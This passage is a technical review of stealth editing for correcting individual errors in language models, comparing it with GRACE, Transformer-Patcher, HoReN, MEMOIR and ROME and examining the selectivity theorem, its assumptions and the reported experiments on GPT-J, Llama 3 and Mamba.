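The first term, $\ell_e$, is small when the model gives the right token. The activation loss $\ell_a$ trains the neuron to activate on the mistake. The two memory losses train it to stay inactive on other inputs, using up to 40,000 feature vectors saved from other examples. The first, $\ell_{m1}$, pushes the highest scores among these vectors below a cut-off, and the second, $\ell_{m2}$, keeps those scores well below the score of the mistake. The experiments used weights of $a = 1$ and $m = 10$.

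The memory losses were essential. Huang and colleagues corrected about 140 mistakes one after another in BART, a question-answering model with 139 million parameters, and averaged the results over 20 runs. At the end, 99% of the corrections still worked and the model kept 99.6% of its accuracy on unseen questions. Without the memory losses, only 21% of the corrections still worked and the model kept 15% of its accuracy. To use this method, an owner therefore needs a good sample of other inputs, which a stealth edit does not require for its detector.

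In one long run, Transformer-Patcher made 2,308 edits on data where the unedited model had made 2,766 mistakes, so some of the added neurons also prevented later mistakes. At the end, 97% of the edits still worked. The model had grown by 4.5% and kept 94.8% of its accuracy on unseen questions. Huang and colleagues suggest using the added neurons as a quick fix, then fine-tuning the model on the accumulated mistakes and removing the neurons.

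### Is GRACE the same mechanism?

Sutton and colleagues argue that GRACE is a variant of a stealth edit. On the unit sphere, a maximum distance between two points is equivalent to a minimum dot product, so a GRACE radius of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a threshold of $\theta = \varepsilon^2/2$.

The argument is sound for normalised vectors, but GRACE as published does not normalise the vectors it compares. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) measured the effect of normalising them in a Llama 3.1 model with 1,000 edits from ZsRE, a set of factual questions. Scaling the vectors to length 1 raised the proportion of reworded questions that received their correction from 0.07 to 0.33, with no measurable loss of specificity.

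When a prompt matches, GRACE uses only the nearest key and applies its value in full, so two corrections never mix. A jet-pack block adds up every correction whose detector responds, each in proportion to its score. The block also scores every token, so it can respond partway through a longer text that begins with the target prompt, whereas GRACE checks only the last token of the prompt.

GRACE has to search a list and choose between two paths, which requires changes to the model's code and, according to Sutton and colleagues, suits graphics processors poorly. A jet-pack block needs only matrix products, ReLU and a normalisation. Still, the slowdown from GRACE seems moderate. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that it made T5 1.32 times slower on average, and that the delay stayed the same as the codebook grew to about 4,500 keys.

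These differences matter less when stored prompts are far apart. On MultiCounterFact, GRACE never adjusted its radii, and its false activations and perplexity ratios were similar to the jet-pack block's.

### What newer memories changed

Most of the newer editors try to make stored corrections cover rewordings, which a stealth edit leaves out on purpose. HoReN keeps GRACE's codebook but accepts a match at a cosine of about 0.80 to 0.85 in Llama models, compared with 0.995 for a stealth edit. It also moves each prompt's vector $q$ a little towards the stored keys before comparing them:

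$$q \leftarrow \mathrm{normalise}\big(0.9\,q + 0.1\,q_{\text{new}}\big),$$

where $q_{\text{new}}$ is a weighted average of the keys, scaled to length 1, with much more weight on the closest ones. If one key dominates the average, a cosine of 0.75 with that key rises to about 0.79. An unrelated prompt is roughly equally far from all the keys and hardly moves towards any of them. This step raised the proportion of reworded questions that received their correction from 0.33 to 0.93. Fang and colleagues prove that repeating the basic form of the step indefinitely would pull every prompt towards the stored keys, related or not, so they apply it only once.

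HoReN held 50,000 corrections in a Llama 3.1 model and scored above 0.89 on the ZsRE dataset for target prompts, rewordings and unrelated questions. But the unrelated questions in ZsRE are easy to tell apart from the corrected ones. In another dataset, WikiBigEdit, the questions that should be unaffected share subjects and relations with the corrections, and the score for leaving them unchanged fell to between 0.63 and 0.68. A wider detector responds to more rewordings, but also to more of the neighbouring prompts that a stealth edit is designed to leave alone.

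*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) stores corrections in a new matrix added beside an existing one. Each correction may change only 4,096 of the new matrix's 14,336 columns. The prompt's strongest activations, after subtracting a mean taken from 100 unrelated prompts, determine which columns. Similar prompts select similar columns, so the overlap shows whether a new prompt matches a stored correction. Two random selections of this size would still share about 1,170 columns, so corrections can overwrite parts of one another. In Llama 3, MEMOIR scored 0.94 on the target prompts with 1,000 corrections and 0.87 with 15,000. GRACE, which gives each entry its own key and value, still scored 0.99 with 15,000.

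Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on the set-up. With 1,000 ZsRE edits in Llama 3 8B, GRACE scored 0.37 on reworded questions in MEMOIR's tests and 0.02 in HoReN's. A middling score on reworded questions can also mean that the correction had no effect on them. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025), GRACE scored 27.5% on reworded ZsRE questions with GPT2-XL, but the unedited model had already scored 27.4%.

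*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores corrections in several side memories and keeps testing them. When too many corrections fail, it discards the side memory with the highest error rate and trains a new one on the failed examples. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores corrections in a memory of embeddings. Each input activates only some of these embeddings, and the method penalises large changes to the ones that unrelated inputs are likely to activate. Its corrections remained effective through 5,000 edits, made in batches of 100.

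*ManiEdit* (2026) objects that memory-based methods need more storage and computation as corrections accumulate, but the storage grows slowly. HoReN needs about 4 million parameters per 1,000 edits, and a jet-pack block in Llama 3 8B needs about 8 million. At these rates, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold tens of thousands of corrections and grow by only a few per cent.

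## Why should a correction leave other prompts alone?

A detector neuron responds to every feature vector inside a small cap of the sphere, so a correction leaves other prompts alone only if their feature vectors rarely land in that cap. Sutton and colleagues proved an upper limit on how often this can happen, which depends on how widely the model's feature vectors are spread. Their proof builds on earlier work on correcting image classifiers.

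### Separating one error from many correct cases

Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2016), in *One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems*, wanted to correct AI systems already in use without retraining them. Their corrector is a small device added to the system. It stores a vector $x$ of the system's internal signals, recorded when the system made an error. For each new case, with vector $y$, it checks whether

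$$\Big\langle \frac{x}{\|x\|},\, y\Big\rangle \ge \|x\|.$$

The corrector computes a weighted sum for each case. If the sum reaches a cut-off, the corrector treats the case as a repeat of the error and changes the system's decision. A single neuron can compute this rule. A stealth edit's detector uses almost the same rule. Its stored vector has length 1, and the threshold $\theta$ lowers the cut-off from 1 to $1-\theta$.

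The rule is simple, but in high dimensions it is surprisingly good at telling one error from millions of correct cases. Multiplying the radius of a ball in $d$ dimensions by a fraction $r$ multiplies its volume by $r^d$. Halving the radius therefore leaves an eighth of the volume in three dimensions and less than $10^{-15}$ of it in 50.

Suppose the vectors are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in 50 dimensions. The error's vector almost certainly lies more than 0.8 from the centre, because the inner ball of radius 0.8 has only 0.0014% of the volume. A flat cut at distance 0.8 slices off a cap that fits inside half a ball of radius 0.6, so the cap has at most $\tfrac12 \times 0.6^{50}$, or about $4\times10^{-12}$, of the volume. With a billion correct cases, the chance that any of them lies in the cap is at most about 0.4%.

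Gorban, Burton and colleagues tested the idea on a neural network they had trained to detect pedestrians. They picked 25 false alarms at random and built a corrector for each. The plain rule removed every false alarm, but on average it also rejected 2.1% of 114,000 correct detections. The network's feature vectors had 4,096 numbers but varied substantially in only 13 or 45 directions, by two standard tests, so they were far from evenly spread. The researchers then whitened the vectors (rescaled them to vary equally in every direction), and the correctors rejected none of the correct detections.

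Separation became harder when one neuron handled several errors. A single neuron could remove 25 false alarms without loss only when the researchers kept more than 87 directions of the data. On a street video from Nottingham, the neuron rejected more correct detections as the number of false alarms it had to remove grew. A stealth edit avoids this difficulty by using one neuron for each target prompt.

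### How uneven can the data be?

Real data do not fill a ball evenly, so mathematicians looked for weaker conditions. In 2009 Donoho and Tanner had already proved that a flat cut can separate each point in a large random set from the rest when the data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) extended the result for simple one-step rules to data whose coordinates vary independently within fixed limits. Separation can still hold when the number of correct cases grows exponentially with the dimension.

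In *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018) found a much more general condition: no region of tiny volume may contain much of the probability. In their proof, they treat a correct case $y$ as confused with the error $x$ when $\langle x,y\rangle > \alpha\langle x,x\rangle$, for some cut-off $\alpha$ between ½ and 1. For a given $y$, this happens only if $x$ lies inside a certain ball of radius at most $1/(2\alpha)$. There is one such small ball for each correct case, and a random error is unlikely to lie in any of them unless the probability is concentrated there.

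The condition allows very uneven data. In 100 dimensions with $\alpha=0.9$, the probability density can rise in places to $0.7^{-100}$, or about $3\times10^{15}$, times the uniform density, and the theorem still separates a random error from 100 million correct cases with more than 99% probability. Only the error has to be random, so the correct cases can arise in any way. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) later gave the best possible estimates for several large classes of distributions, including the Gaussian.

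But data from real systems can form tight clusters that break the condition. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues examined 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people, which a face-recognition network had converted to vectors of 128 numbers. They removed the directions with little variation, which left 57 dimensions, then scaled the vectors to length 1 and counted the pairs that the rule failed to separate. These pairs were about as common as they would be among points spread evenly over a sphere in only 14 to 16 dimensions. When they counted only pairs showing different people, the equivalent dimension rose to between 19 and 27, because photographs of the same person lie close together.

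A few pairs remained inseparable even with $\alpha$ at 0.99. Among them, the researchers found two pairs of identical images with different names. No cut-off can separate two inputs with the same feature vector, whether they are images or prompts.

Clusters matter more as the number of corrections grows. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020) warned that correctors could conflict if a system made too many mistakes. In *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning* (2021), Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues concluded that data with many clusters needed new separation theorems, and proved some.

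### Measuring dimension by counting close pairs

The number of coordinates is therefore a poor guide to how easily a linear rule can separate data. *Relative intrinsic dimensionality is intrinsic to learning* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with points spread evenly through two balls of radius 1. A linear rule can separate the two groups perfectly if the centres are at least 2 apart, even in one dimension, but the best linear rule does little better than chance if the centres are too close together, even in a very high dimension.

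They proposed measuring separability directly. The version in the stealth-editing paper draws two feature vectors, $x$ and $y$, independently from a distribution $D$ and defines the intrinsic dimension at threshold $\delta$ as

$$n(D,\delta) = -1-\log_2 P\big(\langle x-y,\,y\rangle \ge \delta\big).$$

Here $n$ no longer stands for the number of neurons in a block. The probability inside the logarithm is the chance that the two vectors are too close to separate.

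The formula subtracts 1 so that, at $\delta=0$, points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball have intrinsic dimension $d$. For a fixed $x$, the condition $\langle x-y,y\rangle\ge0$ holds when $y$ lies in the smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the centre to $x$. The smaller ball has radius $\|x\|/2$, so it fills a fraction $(\|x\|/2)^d$ of the original ball. The average of $\|x\|^d$ over the original ball is ½, so the probability is $2^{-(d+1)}$ and $n=d$.

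A model's normalised feature vectors all have length 1, so $\langle x-y,y\rangle = \langle x,y\rangle-1$, and the condition holds when the cosine between the two vectors is at least $1+\delta$. At $\delta=0$ only identical vectors would satisfy it, so $\delta$ has to be slightly negative to be useful. Stealth edits use $\delta = 2\theta(\theta-2)$, for a reason given in the proof below. With $\theta=0.005$ this is $-0.01995$, so two prompts count as close when their cosine is at least 0.98, that is, when the angle between them is at most 11.5 degrees.

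With a negative threshold, $n$ no longer corresponds to a number of coordinates. The jet-pack block's value of 16.7 in GPT-J means that about 4.7 in a million random pairs are close. Points spread evenly over a sphere in only seven or eight dimensions would be close about as often. If GPT-J's vectors were spread evenly over a sphere in all 4,096 of their dimensions, close pairs would be too rare to observe. Most of those dimensions therefore don't help separate prompts.

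### The selectivity theorem

Suppose that a stealth edit has a fixed target prompt, a threshold $\theta$ and its centre point at zero, and that other prompts come at random from a distribution $D$. Sutton and colleagues proved that

$$P(\text{false activation}) \le 2^{-\frac12\left(1+n(D,\,\delta)\right)}, \qquad \delta = 2\theta(\theta-2),$$

where $n$ is the intrinsic dimension of the prompts' feature vectors. The proof is short:

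1. The detector responds when the cosine between a prompt's feature vector and the target's is at least $1-\theta$. These vectors form a cap around the target.
2. Two vectors in the cap are furthest apart when they lie at opposite edges. The angle between them is then twice the cap's radius. By the double-angle formula, its cosine is $2(1-\theta)^2-1$, which equals $1+2\theta(\theta-2)$, or $1+\delta$. Any two prompts in the cap are therefore close in the sense used to define $n$.
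3. Let $p$ be the probability that a random prompt lands in the cap. Two independent prompts both land there with probability $p^2$. Whenever they do, they form a close pair, so $p^2$ can't exceed the probability of a close pair, which is $2^{-(1+n)}$ by definition.
4. Taking the square root of both sides gives the theorem.

Suppose a detector responded to 1% of all prompts. Then at least one random pair in 10,000 would be close. If the owner finds far fewer close pairs among ordinary prompts, no detector with this threshold can respond to 1% of those prompts, whatever its target.

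The theorem shows that the rate of false activation is at most the square root of the rate of close pairs. The paper describes the probability of false activation as falling exponentially with the intrinsic dimension $n$, which is true, but largely because $n$ is defined as a logarithm. The theorem guarantees that false activations are rare when the intrinsic dimension is high, but a low dimension doesn't show that a given correction will misfire, since the close pairs may all lie far from its target. Sutton and colleagues therefore go further than the theorem when they claim that this single measure "provably determines" how editable a model is.

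The theorem also gives a higher limit on false activation for a wider detector. When the researchers estimated this limit from factual prompts, it was about 10% or more in most layers of most models at $\theta=0.05$, which counts prompts up to 36 degrees apart as close. At $\theta=0.005$, it was close to zero from the middle layers onwards.

Moving the centre point to protect a neighbouring prompt has a similar cost. A general version of the theorem covers this case with

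$$\delta = \frac{2(1-\theta-\langle\tau,c\rangle)^2}{\|\tau-c\|^2}-2,$$

where $\tau$ is the target's feature vector and $c$ the centre. For the neighbour at cosine 0.996 considered earlier, pairs up to 19 degrees apart count as close instead of 11.5, so the guarantee for all other prompts is weaker.

### What the limit means in practice

For GPT-J's layer 18, the theorem gives the following limits for one correction:

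| Feature vectors | Intrinsic dimension | Close pairs per million | Limit on false activation | False activations per million prompts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-pack block | 16.7 | 4.7 | 0.0022 | about 2,200 |
| GRACE | 13.9 | 33 | 0.0057 | about 5,700 |

Sutton and colleagues give the two dimensions and the limit of 0.0022. The other figures, and the calculations in the rest of this discussion of the limit, follow from the theorem but are not in the paper. The two limits differ much less than the two rates of close pairs because of the square root.

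The limit of 2,200 false activations per million prompts is high for a busy service because it has to cover the worst possible target, one in the middle of the densest cluster of prompts. If the target is instead drawn at random from the same prompts, the average chance of a false activation is at most the chance that two random prompts are close, which is less than five in a million. The rate for real corrections is probably between these two figures, because people are more likely to report errors in answers to popular questions.

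The limit is much less useful for a block with many corrections. Adding up the individual limits for 10,000 detectors gives $10{,}000\times0.0022=22$, which guarantees nothing because a probability can never exceed 1. The sum already passes 1 at about 460 corrections. To keep the sum for 10,000 corrections below 1%, each detector would need a limit of one in a million, which requires an intrinsic dimension of about 39. The paper's results table lists the limit of 0.0022 beside the measured rate for a block of 10,000 corrections, but the theorem proves that limit only for a single correction.

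The owner can do better if no two caps overlap, which is the case when every pair of targets has a cosine below 0.98. Two random prompts can then share at most one cap. If $p_i$ is the probability of landing in cap $i$, the squares $p_1^2+p_2^2+\dots$ together can't exceed the probability of a close pair. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total for $e$ corrections is then at most

$$\sqrt{e}\;2^{-\frac12(1+n)}.$$

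For 10,000 corrections in GPT-J, this is $100\times0.0022$, or 22%. This limit is at least informative, though still far above the few false activations found in tests.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds for any distribution of prompts, but the owner must know the distribution to calculate the limit. Sutton and colleagues mainly used Wikipedia. When they used factual prompts from MultiCounterFact instead, the limit for one detector rose from 0.0022 to 0.0027 in GPT-J, from 0.0007 to 0.0018 in Llama, and from 0.0005 to 0.0048 in Mamba. More of the factual prompts lie close together, probably because they are short statements of similar form. Questions to a company's chatbot could be even more alike, and a limit calculated from Wikipedia would then be too low.

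The prompts must also be drawn independently from a distribution that doesn't change. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, crediting Geoffrey Hinton, observed that real operational data are practically never like this. After a news event, thousands of people may ask nearly the same question within an hour. If that question resembles a target prompt, the rate of false activation in that hour could be far above a limit calculated from last month's prompts.

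Nobody knows the intrinsic dimension exactly, even for a fixed distribution, and the 2023 paper left open how well it can be estimated from a sample. For the stealth-editing experiments, the researchers took one feature vector from each of 20,000 Wikipedia texts and set aside 500 to compute the jet-pack block's mean. The remaining 19,500 vectors form 190 million pairs. If the intrinsic dimension were 16.7, about 890 of these pairs would be close.

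The close pairs are not independent of one another. A single cluster of 43 near-identical texts would produce about 900 of them, so the estimate could change a great deal depending on whether the sample happened to contain such a cluster. A sample with no close pairs would give an infinite estimated dimension and a limit of zero, which no finite sample can justify. The theorem is exact for the true dimension, but the published limits are estimates without a margin of error.

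The theorem covers one feature vector per prompt, but the detector scores every token, including those in the model's answer. If the limit of 0.0022 applied at every token, the limits would add up to more than 1 after about 460 tokens, and many chatbot exchanges are longer than that. The real rate could be much lower, since most tokens in a conversation look nothing like the end of the target prompt. But the Wikipedia sample contained only texts of 2 to 100 tokens, so it can't show how feature vectors behave in long conversations. GRACE avoids the problem by checking only the last token of the prompt.

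The proof also requires the exact detector formula. GPT-J and the jet-pack block meet this requirement, but an in-place edit in Llama or Mamba can only approximate a bias. An owner could allow for a 1% error in the approximation by calculating the limit with $\theta=0.015$ instead of 0.005. The theorem doesn't account for the harm from overwriting an existing neuron.

The limit applies to random prompts, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular one. If 0.2% of a chatbot's users ask something that closely resembles the target prompt, the detector could activate for all of them without exceeding the limit. Some of these prompts may be rewordings that should get the same answer, but others may differ by a name or a date and need a different one. Someone who writes prompts to resemble the target can find false activations far more often than the limit for random prompts. The owner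 would need a worst-case proof to rule out false activations for every possible prompt.

### Limits calculated from test results

An owner can also obtain a guarantee without estimating any dimension. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) describes correctors that accept or reject a classifier's decisions. Their guarantees assume that the test cases are independent draws from the distribution the system will face in use, but the distribution need not be known and the dimension need not be high.

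The guarantees rely on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For $m$ independent test cases, the probability that the observed share of cases below some cut-off differs from the true share by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$, and this bound covers all cut-offs at once. The guarantees are loose because the inequality must hold for every distribution. For example, a corrector tuned to reject 90% of 100 known errors has a guaranteed rejection rate of only about 73% for new ones.

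Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, used the same inequality for detector neurons in image models. They add a neuron that responds to a secret image, so that an owner can later prove where a copied model came from. As with a stealth edit, the neuron should stay off for everything else. If $k$ of $m$ test images activate the detector, they bound the rate of false activation by

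$$1-\sup_{\varepsilon>0}\Big(\frac{m-k}{m}-\varepsilon\Big)\big(1-2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}\big).$$

The paper also gives a geometric bound, but it holds only if the detector points in a random direction, whereas a stealth edit's detector points at its target.

The researchers note that their guarantees can be adapted to the earlier work on stealth edits in language models. Their bound from test results would suit a jet-pack block well, because the owner can count the prompts that activate any detector instead of adding up separate bounds for 10,000 corrections. With no activations among 19,500 Wikipedia prompts, this bound is about 1.5% for the whole block, compared with 22% at best from the selectivity theorem. For a single correction, the selectivity theorem is stronger, since the bound from test results would need more than a million prompts without a false activation to reach 0.0022.

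## How well did the corrections work in experiments?

The selectivity theorem gives an upper limit on how often a detector will respond to the wrong prompt. It doesn't cover whether gradient descent will find a working correction, or what the model loses when a neuron is overwritten. Sutton and colleagues tested both by making single in-place edits in three models: GPT-J from 2021, a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model from 2023 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 2024. They presented the results at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2024. The three models are base models, which continue a text and haven't been trained to follow instructions. They are far weaker than the models behind today's chatbots.

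The researchers drew 1,000 target prompts from each of two datasets, MultiCounterFact and ZsRE, choosing prompts for which the model's answer differed from the dataset's. They made each edit in a model with no other edits and repeated it in every fourth layer. This came to roughly 54,000 edits across the three models. Each edit took 20 to 30 seconds to test on one graphics card, or 300 to 450 hours in total.

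### What the researchers counted

After each edit, the model generated up to 50 tokens in response to the target prompt. The edit counted as a success if the output began with the first token of the dataset's answer and contained the whole answer. A program can check this quickly, but the rule doesn't account for meaning. If the right answer is "Hungarian", the output "Hungarian was never spoken on the show" passes, while "the Hungarian language" fails because it starts with the wrong token.

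The rule is also based on only one output per edit. Chatbots usually choose each token with some randomness, so a correction that makes the right first token 90% likely would pass most single tests but still give one user in ten the wrong first token.

The researchers counted false activations by running each detector on all the other prompts in its dataset and on 20,000 Wikipedia texts. Any positive score counted as a false activation.

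The perplexity ratio measures changes to the model's other answers. The original model continues some other prompt until the prompt and continuation together are 50 tokens long. Both models then assign a probability to this text $t$, and the ratio is

$$R = \left(\frac{P_{\text{original}}(t)}{P_{\text{edited}}(t)}\right)^{1/50}.$$

The root makes $R$ an average per token, so a small excess over 1 compounds over the text. At $R = 1.01$, the original model assigns the whole text about 1.6 times the probability that the edited model does. For each edit, the researchers averaged $R$ over 500 other prompts from the same dataset.

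An average ratio near 1 can hide a badly damaged answer. If 499 prompts had a ratio of exactly 1 and one had a ratio of 1.35, the average would be 1.0007, although the edited model would give that one answer a probability millions of times lower than the original model did. The count of false activations helps catch such cases, because an edit is unlikely to change an answer that much unless its detector responds.

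### Results by depth

In the middle and later layers of all three models, virtually none of the other prompts activated a detector. The first version of the paper, *Stealth edits for provably fixing or attacking large language models* (2024), reports the same result for the Wikipedia texts and calls early layers "poor locations for editing". Edits in early layers also generally succeeded less often.

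The paper shows the success rates for single edits only as curves, so an owner can't read off the exact share of errors that single edits would correct. The test with 10,000 corrections doesn't give this figure either, because it left out the failures.

The test for false activations was demanding in one respect. Many MultiCounterFact prompts share a template, so the detector for "The native language of Patrick Devedjian is" had to stay off when the same sentence contained another person's name. But the dataset has few prompts that ask something different about the same person, and those might also lie close to the target. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues found in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* that editors which attach an adapter to the model often apply a correction to irrelevant prompts that share words with the target. Some of these editors accept much looser matches than a stealth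 edit does, so the finding may not carry over. Still, prompts that reuse the target's words are the obvious ones to check for false activations, and a random sample contains few of them.

The first version of the paper also listed the structured prompts in both datasets as a limitation. The published version omits this, but it still applies because people who type questions into a chatbot make spelling mistakes, add background and ask two things at once.

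### Text from other sources

Sutton and colleagues also built detectors for 1,000 MultiCounterFact prompts and ran them on Pile-10k, a set of 10,000 documents that includes web pages, scientific papers and computer code. The detectors in Llama's layer 21 responded to none of the 9,710 documents tested, and those in GPT-J's layer 18 responded to none of the 8,640 tested. The remaining documents were too long for the graphics card's memory or for the model.

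In Mamba's layer 33, the average rate of false activation was 0.0155%. The paper doesn't specify whether this is a share of documents or of tokens. If it is a share of documents, each detector responded to one or two of the 10,000 documents on average. If it is a share of tokens, each responded to about 2,000 of the 12.8 million tokens. Even if it is a share of documents, a model with a thousand such detectors, one for each correction, would have about 1,550 false activations across the 10,000 documents, though many might occur in the same few documents.

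These documents average about 830 tokens in Llama's test, while the Wikipedia samples had at most 100. The zeros are therefore good evidence that a correction stays off throughout a long text if the detectors scored every token, but much weaker evidence if they scored only the last token of each document. The paper lists the number of tokens beside the number of documents, which suggests that the detectors scored every token.

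### Comparison with ROME

ROME, a widely used locate-and-edit method, changes a fact by updating a weight matrix that all prompts share. The researchers made 1,000 single edits from MultiCounterFact with each method and compared the perplexity ratios. The last column, calculated from the averages, gives the effect on a 50-token text written by the original model.

| Model and layer | Method | Perplexity ratio | The original text becomes |
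|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | ROME | 1.0363 ± 0.0158 | about 6 times less likely |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | Stealth edit | 1.0007 ± 0.0007 | about 3% less likely |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | ROME | 1.0680 ± 0.0427 | about 27 times less likely |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | Stealth edit | 1.0008 ± 0.0007 | about 4% less likely |

The excess over 1 was about 50 times smaller for stealth edits than for ROME in Llama, and 85 times smaller in GPT-J. This is the paper's clearest result in favour of the method. ROME is meant to change related answers too, but few of the 500 randomly chosen factual prompts would be related to any one edit, so most of its effect on them was unwanted.

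The paper gives the same layers for both methods, and these layers suit stealth edits, so ROME might have disturbed the models less in a layer chosen for it. The researchers also didn't test whether either method's corrections held for reworded prompts, which ROME's wider effect is supposed to achieve.

The researchers expected all the methods to be about equally good at producing the right answer to a single target prompt, because each depends on finding a suitable output vector for one block. They give no figures for this, but separate tests on the older GPT2-XL model, in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, are consistent with it. On the CounterFact dataset, ROME scored 99.4% on target prompts, GRACE 99.6% and Transformer-Patcher 99.0%. Scores for leaving unrelated answers unchanged differed more, with ROME at 95.9%, GRACE at 98.6% and Transformer-Patcher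 at 88.2%. Storing corrections individually therefore doesn't by itself make an editor more selective than ROME. Transformer-Patcher learns its detector from examples, and in this test the detector evidently learned to respond to too many prompts.

### What removing the neuron does

An in-place edit can change other answers in two ways. The detector may respond to the wrong prompts, or the model may lose what the overwritten neuron contributed. To separate these effects, the researchers set the same neuron's weights and biases to zero without inserting a correction. Like a detector that stays off, a zeroed neuron adds practically nothing to the block's output, so if the edited model changes other answers more than the model with the zeroed neuron does, the detector must be responding to the wrong prompts.

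The researchers measured the control's perplexity ratio on 500 prompts from each of three sources: MultiCounterFact, ZsRE and the first ten words of Pile-10k documents. In the later layers, removing the neuron accounted for most of the small rise in perplexity that an edit caused. In Mamba's early layers, the edit itself appeared to add more, which fits the low intrinsic dimension in those layers.

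So in a well-chosen layer, most of the remaining disturbance has little to do with the correction. The first edit to a layer always overwrites the same neuron, so the owner can measure the effect of losing it once, before making any correction. A jet-pack block avoids this loss. In GPT-J, a block with 10,000 corrections gave a ratio of 1.0007 on other factual prompts, about the same as the 1.0008 from one in-place edit. In Llama, the block's ratio was higher, at 1.0012 compared with 1.0007 for one in-place edit.

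### Benchmark scores

A model could get worse at some task even if its perplexity stayed the same, so the researchers ran several standard tests on five versions of GPT-J: the original, one with the neuron zeroed, and three with one randomly chosen correction each. They did not run these tests on Llama or Mamba. Tests whose names begin with "tiny" are larger tests cut down to about 100 questions.

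| Test | Score from guessing | Original GPT-J | Neuron zeroed | Each edited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tinyARC (school science) | about 25% | 48.9% | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| tinyHellaswag (everyday situations) | 25% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| tinyWinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 50% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| tinyGSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | about 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | about 10% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

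The last two tests could hardly have revealed any damage, because GPT-J had little ability to lose on either. Before any edits, it did little better than guessing on MMLU-Pro, whose questions mostly have ten possible answers, and it failed almost every mathematics problem. Llama 3, which was already part of the study, would have been a better subject for both tests.

GPT-J's scores on the other three tests were high enough that severe general damage would have lowered them, so the results rule out such damage. The only change was a drop of half a percentage point on tinyARC, which could come from a single question. The model with the zeroed neuron had the same drop, so the corrections did not cause it.

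The three edited models add less evidence than they seem to. All three lost the same neuron, and each is practically identical to the model with that neuron zeroed as long as its detector stays off. In effect, the researchers ran the same tests on the same altered model four times. Three edits are also too few to reliably catch an occasional bad one. If one edit in ten did serious harm, a random sample of three would contain no harmful edits 73% of the time.

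A further check looks stronger because all five models had the same perplexity, 18.5724 per word, on the full Pile-10k documents. This is surprising, since an edit to GPT-J raised perplexity on other factual prompts by 0.08% on average, and the same rise here would have given about 18.587. The difference may arise because the perplexity ratio uses text that the original model generated. That model already gives the text a high probability, so almost any disturbance lowers it. On text written by people, the same disturbance makes some tokens more likely and others less, and the changes can cancel out. Unchanged perplexity on ordinary documents is therefore compatible with small changes in individual predictions, and the tinyARC score suggests that there were some.

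### Reading the corrected answers

The paper shows one edited output for each of the three models. All of them meet the success criterion, but a model's owner would be happy with only some of the text.

After the edit, GPT-J completes "The language of X-Faktor was" with "Hungarian, but the music was in English." "Hungarian" is correct, since X-Faktor is a Hungarian television talent show, but the description that follows is muddled. It mentions who wrote "the lyrics", as if X-Faktor were a song or a musical.

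The edited Mamba model correctly outputs French as the native language of the politician Patrick Devedjian, but then gives his birthplace as Paris instead of Fontainebleau. The edit did not necessarily cause this error, since the unedited model might have made it too. Either way, a user would read a false statement immediately after the corrected one.

Llama's output reads most naturally. It continues "Louane, a native" with "French singer, songwriter, and actress". However, the dataset's prompt is about her native language, and "French" here describes her nationality, so the output contains the required word but doesn't say what her native language is.

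The original answer, "of Normandy, France", was also wrong, since Louane comes from Hénin-Beaumont in the far north. But an unfinished statement like this one has many true continuations. A base model makes no error by choosing one that differs from the dataset's, though the experiments counted this as a hallucination. In such cases the dataset's word may already have been fairly likely, which would make it easier to install than a correction to a false answer that the model strongly prefers. The researchers did not report separate results for true and false original answers.

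The answers in the datasets are also short, often a single word or a name, so the success rates don't measure how often gradient descent can make the model produce a full sentence with its qualifications, which a chatbot's owner would usually need.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

No published replication of the corrective experiments appears to exist, whether on the original three models or on newer, instruction-tuned or reasoning models, although the project's page, *Stealth edits for provably fixing or attacking large language models*, provides scripts for rerunning the experiments and an interactive demonstration. The page links to the base version of Llama 3, not the version trained for conversation.

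*Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) cites the paper to warn that people can misuse editing methods. The closest evidence from a newer language model comes from HoReN's tests in Llama 3.1, which suggest that matching normalised feature vectors still works there. But HoReN accepts far looser matches than a stealth edit does, so its tests don't show how selective a stealth edit would be.

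Results may differ in a chat model because the software around it places fixed markers before and after each question, so the last few tokens before the answer are always the same. Feature vectors at the last token may then be more alike than in the base models, and a threshold of 0.005 might allow more false activations. An owner could check this easily by estimating the intrinsic dimension from real conversations, including the markers.

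Reasoning models raise a different problem because they may write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, whereas a stealth edit acts at the last token of the prompt. The edit would have to steer the start of the working and still determine a conclusion much later. If the model checks its own reasoning, it might also return to the old answer. The 2024 success rule wouldn't fit such a model, since the model's first token belongs to the working, and a 50-token test would often end before the answer begins.

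## Does a correction hold when the question is worded differently?

In the experiments on stealth edits, each corrected model received the exact target prompt. A chatbot user is unlikely to type those exact words. They might ask "Which language is X-Faktor in?", ask in Hungarian, or raise the subject halfway through a conversation, and may still get the old wrong answer in each case.

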